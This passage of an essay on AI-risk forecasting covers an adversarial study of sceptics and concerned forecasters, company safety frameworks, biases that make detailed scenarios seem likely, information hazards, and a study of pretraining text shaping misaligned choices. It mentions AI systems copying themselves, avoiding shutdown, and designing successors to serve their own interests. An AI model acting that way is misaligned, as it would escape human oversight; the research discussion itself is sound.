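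Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap between the groups. At the end, each group wrote down the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. For example, both groups wrote that killing everyone would be very hard and that many things would have to go wrong first. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence in one place and strong evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because people can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary also noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned case left out the first claim on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

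The participants also looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the organisers thought of about 250 and made forecasts for the most promising. The table shows what each group's median estimate of existential catastrophe would become if some of these events happened.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate, for comparison | 25 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
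| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild | 25 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Superforecasters as a group change their views on AI risk | 28 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 6 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 2 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
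| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 40 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

The concerned group and the sceptics would each be swayed mainly by people who share their views. If alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group would be greatly reassured, but the median sceptic would not react. Popular topics such as economic growth over the next few years and compulsory testing of AI models hardly mattered to either group.

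The question about evaluators did the most to bring the groups together, but the effect was small. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5 per cent. Most of this reduction would come from concerned participants worrying less if evaluators had found none of these abilities by 2030. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if evaluators did find them, but they gave that only a 1 per cent chance.

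The groups agreed more about the distant future, as their median forecasts show.

| Forecast | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, AI outperforms humans in over 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work | 88 per cent | 90 per cent |
| AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 | 12 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction by 2100 | 3 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
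| People use AI to cause human extinction by 2100 | 0.5 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 40 per cent | 30 per cent |

The two groups disagreed mainly about accidents, which here include extinction that an AI brings about on its own. The concerned group's estimates for such extinction were 300 to 600 times the sceptics', compared with about 17 times for misuse. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but the sceptics thought it would take much longer to become dangerous. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

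Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that events before 2030 explain little of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group. They attribute more of it to differences in long-term expectations and general outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out.

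The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Its outcome is not unusual for adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34 per cent reported a change in beliefs, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated, often because they had come to see more clearly when each side's theory applied.

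The study was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed. Some answers were also unstable. Asked to suppose that AI had caused two deadly disasters, the second worse than the first, the concerned group gave a median estimate of 37 per cent after about ten minutes' thought and 17 per cent after about an hour. The table of cruxes is therefore a rough guide to what people think would change their minds, and they may react differently to real events.

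### What the study suggests about pathways

Rosenberg and colleagues did not compare giving participants detailed pathways with giving them general warnings, so they could not test whether detail helps. They leave the influence of different "stories" about AI to future research. But the study shows that people can learn what they disagree about without their probability estimates moving much closer. The participants' comments suggest that a detailed pathway could easily have the same result.

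When concerned participants listed the sceptics' best arguments, two mentioned stories. One, whom the study calls Yael, wrote that there was no "very concrete story for everybody dying". Another, Pascal, wrote that a story showing how a catastrophe could happen is "not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast". Someone who describes a pathway in detail answers the first argument but still faces the second.

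The sceptics also tended to count each step as another thing that had to go wrong, so a longer story could make extinction look less likely to them. Many concerned participants thought instead that survival required everything to go right. Yael described both extinction and survival as "conjunctive", meaning that each would require many things to happen together. Someone who thinks survival is fragile may not need a specific pathway to think extinction likely. Teshi, a concerned participant who put the chance of extinction at around 60 per cent, did not claim to know how it would happen.

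Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what the sceptics' resistance meant. One suggested that people who predict a break with history naturally need longer arguments than people who expect history to continue. Another agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is too weak. This is a fair point, but those records are for short-term questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and specialists performed about equally well on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. This gives neither group a reason to simply defer to the other.

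People who disagree are most likely to reach agreement about a pathway if its early steps are visible, because the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face was only a partial demonstration, because OpenAI could still shut its agents down, but asking the 22 participants for their estimates again would still be useful.

### Acting out a scenario

Tabletop exercises seem better suited to creating common knowledge. The players negotiate and choose their moves in character, and the organisers work out what happens next. Everyone sees how everyone else reacts, as Alder and Birch did when they heard the evidence together. An official who would feel foolish raising the subject at work can raise it in character.

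The best-known results concern the ideas that games produce, not changes in what players believe. The *AI 2027* team, who organised AI Futures Project's games, learned from them about the political uses of a lie detector. RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise produced a list of priorities for governments. Neither result shows whether the players' views of the danger moved closer together.

Players may also agree because of the game's starting scenario. AI Futures Project's games begin after China has stolen an American AI system, so players could all come away expecting a race without having discussed whether one is likely.

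A good way for researchers to test this would be to ask players privately for their own estimates and their guesses about the other players' answers, before the game, just afterwards and some months later. If the guesses became more accurate, the game would have brought the players closer to common knowledge, even if their estimates remained far apart.

### Rules that require a description

Governments can make companies describe dangers in a common form. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

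Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to identify the systemic risks of their models and write scenarios for each one. They decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. Every signatory must consider loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the exercise covers both accidents and misuse.

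The companies then build risk models from the scenarios. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they should use these models to help decide what to test, and they must eventually estimate how likely and severe each risk is. Advocates of event trees recommend something similar, although the code lets companies choose their method.

The European Commission (2025) listed the signatories in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed the code, xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused. A company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way. The Act as passed in 2024 allowed the Commission to start fining these developers in August 2026.

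Companies send their full descriptions to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets summaries at most. The AI Office can therefore compare how different companies see the same danger, but the companies can't see one another's descriptions. They are a little like Alder and Birch after the private letters, except that the AI Office knows what each company thinks and could bring them together.

California's SB-53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Publication lets rivals and outsiders read the same description, which is a step towards common knowledge. But the fines also give companies a reason to promise little and describe it vaguely.

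### What companies have written

Many companies' descriptions were vague even before these rules could have had much effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54 per cent.

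Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. xAI divided the AI-assisted design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. No company published probabilities or severities for its risk models, and none committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed.

Meta's framework contains an example of a useful description. One outcome it is meant to prevent is an AI system breaking into a well-protected company network without human help. In the accompanying scenario, the system carries out every stage of the attack, then steals the company's most valuable secrets or holds them to ransom. It does this much more cheaply than hired criminals could, or in a short time. The framework also names an ability that would make the scenario possible, which is reliably solving complex hacking challenges at a professional level.

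Outsiders can compare this scenario with later events. GPT-6.2 Astra came close to the scenario when it took over the UK AI Security Institute's test network cheaply and without human help, although the test conditions favoured the attacker. Outsiders could not make this comparison if the framework contained only a promise to prevent "severe harm".

Specific commitments also make it easier to notice when a company weakens them. xAI's draft framework contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests.

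But a company can describe a danger clearly without promising much. Meta committed to stopping development if it could not reduce the risk, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" the scenario. That condition may never apply if a rival's model already enables the same scenario. Anthropic similarly said in its framework that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Alder and Birch each needed confidence in the other before pausing, but clauses like these give each company a reason to continue development if the other does.

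Stelling and colleagues' scores reflect only whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. Some companies may also do better work than they publish. The reviewers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the reviewers assessed.

Even so, the review found a consistent difference between misuse and accidents. xAI defined how much harm from misuse it was trying to prevent but set no such limit for loss of control, and Google DeepMind described its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory. Measures against loss of control were the weakest part of the companies' plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6 per cent. The forecasters also disagreed most about loss of control.

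Cohere excluded the risk of autonomous AI, partly because studies of it often lacked "clear theoretical threat models". A vague threat model doesn't mean the danger is small, but Cohere's decision shows that a company may not prepare for a danger if nobody has clearly described how it could happen.

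## Why detailed stories can mislead

Describing a danger clearly can also make it seem more likely than it is. Adding a detail to a story can never make the story more probable. Every future in which an AI agent blacks out a region during a cold spell is also a future in which an AI agent blacks out a region, so the first can't be more likely than the second. A story with many uncertain details is very unlikely to be right about all of them, which fits Christiano's remark that concrete stories are almost certainly wrong.

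Most people accept the rule in the abstract but break it when they hear a good story. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this mistake, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85 per cent thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The students seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda. Doctors made the same mistake about patients. On average, 91 per cent ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

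### A cause makes an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students for the probability of various events in 1983, and in July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Half of each group saw only an outcome, and the other half saw the outcome with a possible cause. For example, some forecasters judged the chance of "a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the USA and the Soviet Union", while others judged the chance of both "a Russian invasion of Poland" and the same suspension.

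| Who answered | Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2 per cent | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1 per cent |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14 per cent | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47 per cent |
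| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | 0.22 per cent | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American consumption falls by 30 per cent | 0.36 per cent |

The estimates are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers can't dominate. In all three cases the longer statement got the higher estimate, and for the suspension of relations it was more than three times as high. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this gap can't be explained by forecasters taking the short statement to mean a suspension without an invasion because they had compared it with the longer one, since each forecaster saw only one statement.

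Tversky and Kahneman think the mistake arises because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. If the Soviet Union had invaded Poland, a break in relations would have been quite likely, and that thought raised people's estimates of both happening. Readers of a long AI scenario can make the same mistake at every step. Someone who has followed *AI 2027* as far as 2029 may find it believable that two AIs would propose a peace treaty that serves themselves, but they are judging this as if everything earlier in the story had already happened.

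Adding a motive to a story can make it seem more probable, just as adding a cause can. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank several possible findings by probability. Some students read that he had killed an employee, and others read that he had done so "to prevent him from talking to the police". Students ranked the version with the motive as more probable, although it excludes revenge, self-defence and every other motive. In similar problems, a motive had this effect if it explained the act, seemed fairly likely in itself and did not come to mind at once. This is a problem for people who write scenarios, because they hope to find plausible causes that nobody had thought of, such as the lie detector that led to a coup in one of AI Futures Project's games. A reader could easily rate a coup that depends on a lie detector as more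 probable than a coup of any kind.

A detailed forecast may be more useful than a vague one even though it is less likely to be right. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of forecasting inflation of 6 to 9 per cent rather than 3 to 12 per cent. They also accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible. They object to using scenarios as the main way of judging probability, partly because this favours outcomes that follow from one chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. Reassuring stories can therefore mislead as much as alarming ones, since a scenario in which a safety plan works at every stage leaves out the many small things that could each have ruined it.

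### Imagining an event

A story may not need a convincing cause to make an event seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine the result of the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's results.

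Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no further difference. An event seems to become more believable simply because it is easier to picture. The football results show that the effect isn't universal, and both experiments concerned familiar events that students already had other information about. The effect might be stronger for a subject like AI takeover, where people have less to go on, but Carroll's experiments didn't test this.

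This effect should worry writers at least as much as readers. AI Futures Project admits in a footnote that people who have described a future in painstaking detail may overestimate its likelihood, because they find it easier to imagine than the futures they haven't described. Players in a tabletop exercise are probably at risk too, because they spend hours imagining one future. The underwriters in the "dark speculation" proposal are probably also at risk, even if they work apart from the writers.

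### Splitting a possibility into parts

Some researchers avoid long stories and list many short pathways instead, but a list can also mislead by making an outcome seem more likely. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) argues that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more explicit description of the same event usually gets a higher probability. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident", though the two mean the same thing.

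In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "an AI agent causes a blackout" has a support of 2 and "no AI agent causes a blackout" has a support of 8. The judged probability that an agent causes a blackout is then 2/10, or 20 per cent. An analyst now replaces the first description with four ways an agent could cause a blackout, each with a support of 1. Their total support is 4, so the judged probability rises to 4/12, or 33 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything new about power grids. If the analyst had instead described several ways the grid could stay up, doubling the support for the alternative to 16, the probability would have fallen to 2/18, or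 11 per cent.

Doctors judge probabilities much as the theory predicts. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged the chance of only one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14 per cent for dying in hospital, 26 per cent for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 per cent for living between one and ten years, and 69 per cent for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the figures should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 164. Medical students were asked about only two outcomes. Half judged the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital and half the chance that he would die, and their average answers were 78 and 21 per cent, which add up to 99.

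The effect can be large. *Auditor Probability Judgments* describes an experiment in which experienced accountants more than doubled their probability estimate for a hypothesis when it was split into four parts. But the effect can reverse if the parts are weak examples. Students thought "death from a natural cause" was more likely than an equivalent description that named only improbable natural causes. A list of far-fetched ways for AI to destroy humanity might therefore worry readers less than a plain warning would.

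### What is missing from the list

An incomplete list creates a different mistake, which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) studied in *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978. They used a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. Its seven main branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Some experienced mechanics saw the whole diagram, imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Others saw a version with three branches missing.

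The mechanics with the shorter diagram should have moved all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems", but they moved only about half and assigned the rest to the causes shown. People who weren't mechanics did worse. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who know more about a subject make a smaller mistake of this kind but don't fully correct for it. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when the researchers split it into two.

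A list of pathways can therefore lead readers to overestimate the pathways it includes and overlook the ones it omits. Suppose that the known pathways to some disaster have a combined probability of 4 per cent, and that a vivid list makes readers think it is 6 per cent. If unlisted pathways add another 5 per cent, readers overestimate the risk from the listed pathways but still underestimate the total, which is 9 per cent. Nobody can tell in general which of the two mistakes is larger. Critics who say that detailed stories exaggerate the risk from AI may therefore be wrong about the overall risk, even if each story makes its own pathway seem too likely.

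Another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues shows both mistakes in the same answers. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors divided a probability of 100 per cent between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50 per cent, while the second gave it and the three added diagnoses a total of 69 per cent. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31 per cent on the short list and 16 per cent on the long one.

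Lists can also affect what people do. In another experiment, 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. Of those whose description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan, compared with 32 per cent when it also named several more serious conditions. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible. Similarly, a government that reads a report about engineered viruses and cyberattacks, with a line at the end about "other risks", could spend too little on those other risks.

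### Forecasters who use scenarios

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's summary of the book, the experts usually chose between three outcomes and did barely better than if they had given each outcome a probability of one third. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

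Tetlock also had experts work through scenarios of how a country's future might unfold. So many futures came to seem plausible that the experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The foxes made this mistake more than the hedgehogs because they were better at seeing how each story could come true, and so raised their estimates for one story after another without lowering the rest. We would normally want open-minded people to judge a set of AI scenarios, but Tetlock's exercises suggest that they need some safeguard against rating too many of the scenarios as likely.

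A forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies gives a more favourable picture. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to consider more possible futures and use decision trees. It also taught them not to predict too much change or give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than one. Probability training taught people to consider how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and avoid common errors such as overconfidence.

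The volunteers then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. Mellers and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Scores run from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table shows the average first-year scores for forecasts made during a question's first week.

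| How they worked | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, but able to see other people's forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Over the whole year, probability training was significantly better than scenario training, which was significantly better than no training. But in the last week before a question closed, teams with scenario training scored 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.22 of teams with no training.

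*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis by some of the same researchers, was more favourable to scenario training. It covered only people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions. Scenario training improved their scores by 11 per cent and probability training by 10 per cent, a difference that was not significant. The organisers combined the two courses in the second year, so scenario training was tested on its own for only one year.

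These results don't contradict Tetlock's, because the scenario course warned people about the mistake that Tetlock's experts made. Thinking about many futures seems to help forecasters who also keep their probabilities consistent. But the course didn't involve writing or reading a long story, and the questions stayed open for only about three months on average, so the tournament can't show that *AI 2027* makes anyone better at forecasting 2030.

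Chang and colleagues also asked trained forecasters in the fourth year which principles they had used. The forecasts that relied on comparison with similar past events scored best. No AI takeover has happened, so forecasters cannot compare a whole takeover story with past cases. They can, however, break the story into steps and compare those with the many past events that resemble them, such as companies ignoring their own safety staff or soldiers refusing orders.

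### What the defenders concede

AI Futures Project acknowledges four drawbacks in its defence of scenario scrutiny. One is that readers get stuck on incidental details. A scenario has to choose one course of events, and it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Readers therefore can't tell which events the writers are confident about, or which ones the argument depends on. The project recommends footnotes, expandable boxes and supplementary material. These help careful readers most, and they add to the second drawback, length. A busy official can take in a list of principles at a glance but may never finish a scenario, so the project suggests providing one as well as the scenario.

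The third cost is illusory confidence. Writers who have made their views concrete may become surer of them while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. AI Futures Project replies that writing a scenario still removes more confusion than arguing in the abstract, and that outside reviewers can catch the confusion that remains. Both claims are plausible, though the post offers no evidence for the first. But a good story may sway the reviewers too. It would help to have them write down their probability for the outcome before reading the draft, and to ask anyone whose estimate rose which step persuaded them.

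The fourth cost, which the project considers perhaps the biggest, is anchoring on one scenario. Even a writer's best guess about the future may be unlikely, and a policy that suits only that future could fail in all the others. The project's remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and turning points.

### Which remedies work

Several scenarios are better than one if they differ substantially. The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event up to late 2027, so reading both doesn't make a reader less inclined to expect fast progress. Support theory and Tetlock's exercises also suggest that five stories of catastrophe would make catastrophe seem more likely than one story would. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend spelling out the alternative to the possibility being judged, and comparing possibilities in similar detail. For AI, this means describing good and uneventful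 outcomes as fully as disasters. Uneventful futures are dull to write about, so writers will probably leave them out unless someone insists on including them.

Marking each step with a confidence level would deal with the complaint that readers can't tell firm claims from guesses. But readers who see "likely" beside every step may conclude that the ending is likely, so the writer should also give a figure for the whole chain. Counts may work better than percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure. When the question asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25 per cent did so, and the share fell to 11 per cent among students who first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. The writer of a scenario could say that, out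 of 100 imagined futures, 60 get past the first step, 36 get past the second and only 8 reach the blackout.

An explicit "other" category is useful because it reminds people that the list is incomplete, but the mechanics and the Stanford doctors both had one and gave it too little probability. The doctors gave it more when some of the possibilities it covered were listed. It would therefore make sense to have people who didn't write the list spend an hour adding to it before anyone estimates probabilities. What they find gives a rough idea of how much is still missing.

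Making probabilities add up to one prevents the most obvious contradictions, such as the Tel Aviv physicians' 164 per cent, but it doesn't make the individual figures right. The Stanford doctors' figures had to total exactly 100 per cent, and their estimate for gastroenteritis still doubled when the list was short. Dividing each of the Tel Aviv figures by 1.64 would bring the total to 100 per cent, but this assumes that the physicians exaggerated every outcome in the same proportion.

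The rule also applies only to outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility. Pathways to harm often don't, since a cyberattack and an engineered virus can happen in the same year. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the chances of catastrophe from all the risks add up to well over 100 per cent without contradiction. Only the chances of the five levels of harm within each risk had to add up to 100. An expert with no idea might give each level 20 points, which would put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, close to the survey's highest average. The experts weren't all doing this, since their averages for some risks were below 10 per cent. But the researchers could learn how much the division of the scale affects each figure by repeating the survey with three levels for some experts and eight for others, while keeping the definition of a catastrophe the same.

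## When publishing a pathway can do harm

A pathway can do harm even if every step is right and readers judge its probability correctly. It might help someone carry out an attack. AI companies might train models on it, and the models might then behave like the AI it describes. The pathway might also frighten people into violence or supporting bad laws.

### Helping attackers

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) distinguishes dangerous ideas from dangerous data. The idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb may be enough for a well-prepared developer, who can work out the details. A blueprint for the bomb is an example of data. An attacker also needs the practical skill to turn the idea and the data into a working weapon, which scientists seldom write down in full.

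Critch's production web scenario is of almost no use to an attacker, because no single person could bring it about. But a description of a misuse pathway gives an attacker at least an idea, and it can help even if the idea is already public, because it draws attention to it. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to find one that would work. A report on society's worst weaknesses makes that search easier, especially if the report is accurate.

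Publicly showing concern about a weapon can be enough to prompt others to pursue it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan learned that those powers thought the weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme.

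Secrecy can also do harm, because it keeps information from people who would use it well. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations published a study of an altered mouse virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could alter smallpox, a related virus, in a similar way. The Australian government thought publication was safer, partly because another laboratory might otherwise make the same kind of change without realising the danger. Some experts also thought the study had helped defenders by showing that they could not rely on a vaccine alone, which prompted work on drugs.

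In 2013, researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it. Withholding the sequence also made it harder for other laboratories to develop a treatment. When other laboratories eventually obtained the organism, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins, so the secrecy had helped prolong a false alarm.

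Lewis and colleagues conclude that at least limited disclosure was probably right for the toxin, which could have been used as a weapon of terror but probably could not have caused a global catastrophe. They set a higher bar for disclosing the mouse virus work, because an altered smallpox could threaten civilisation. Authors should also decide early whether to publish, because a public argument about suppressing a finding draws attackers' attention to it. Bostrom points out that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

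A detail is most dangerous if it supplies the part of an attack that is hardest to work out. In the earlier invented example, AI had raised the attacker's chance of acquiring the knowledge to 0.9, but the chance of carrying out the plan was still 0.05. A publication that supplied all the missing knowledge would raise the overall chance of success by only a ninth, while one that made the plan certain to work would multiply it by 20.

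The harm from publishing also depends on who the likely attackers are. A government with its own laboratories will probably find an obvious weakness on its own, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. But many unskilled attackers might never have found it, and publishing could help them. AI makes this harder to judge, because a model that can fill in missing steps makes a brief hint more useful to a novice. Lewis and colleagues sensibly recommend considering what technology will soon make possible, as well as what it makes possible now.

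### Between openness and secrecy

Defenders often need details that the public does not. An engineer can't repair a vulnerable machine without knowing which one it is, but a voter only needs to know that the weakness exists and who should fix it. An author can publish everything, publish a description without the instructions, or give the full account only to selected people.

| Form | What it contains | Who can check it | Main drawback |
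|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Stages, data and methods | Anyone with the expertise | Attackers get everything that defenders get |
| Non-operational description | Causes, stages and safeguards | Anyone can check the logic, but not whether a particular method works | It can still draw attention to a weakness |
| Restricted circulation | Full details | Only the people who receive it | Mistakes may last longer, and the details may leak |

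Sienicki and Sienicki call their analysis of how AI could eliminate humanity "deliberately non-operational". For sudden catastrophes, they describe a chain in which a hazard involving AI arises, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, civilisation suffers a catastrophe and humanity fails to recover. A reader can ask why a safeguard would fail at any of these links without learning how to defeat it. This level of detail is enough for a debate about whether to invest in recovery plans, but a scientist who has to develop a treatment for a particular disease needs more.

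Publishers can restrict circulation by verifying who is asking for sensitive data, and scientists can report a result without pointing out how someone might misuse it. Lewis and colleagues also mention writing in jargon that only professionals understand, though this offers less protection now that anyone can ask an AI model to explain it. The risk descriptions that companies send to the EU's AI Office are another example of restricted circulation.

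*Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* gives similar advice to people who find a flaw in the tools that screen orders for synthetic genetic material. They should take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard, and leave any laboratory demonstration to professionals working under suitable security. Someone who has thought of a new pathway could likewise explain the weakness to those who can fix it, without building or testing an attack.

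### Teaching AI systems to misbehave

Language models learn from text that includes stories about AI systems that deceive people and resist shutdown. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model might draw on those stories to predict what an AI assistant would do. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies it, calls it still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

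Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000, using a list of terms. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

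They then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. One question asks whether the model would design its successor to serve its own interests, as Agent-4 does. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the article-based questions, but not those in the textbook-based ones. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any chatbot training.

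| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

The results support the worry, but the evidence about harmful stories is weaker than the evidence about helpful ones. Removing discussion of AI made the model choose better, so something in ordinary text was making it choose worse. But adding many documents about bad AI had only a small effect on the questions they resembled and none on the others. A score of 51 per cent doesn't show a strong preference for misbehaviour, because a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time.

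Further training of the kind companies do before releasing a model reduced the differences but did not remove them. After this training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time and the model with good examples 9 per cent. The model trained on more text about bad AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. But adding documents about bad AI only towards the end of the main training could cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

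The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could not afford to repeat each training run to see how much the results varied by chance. The further training was also simpler than the training leading companies use. The experiment therefore cannot show how much a published scenario affects the behaviour of a current AI agent.

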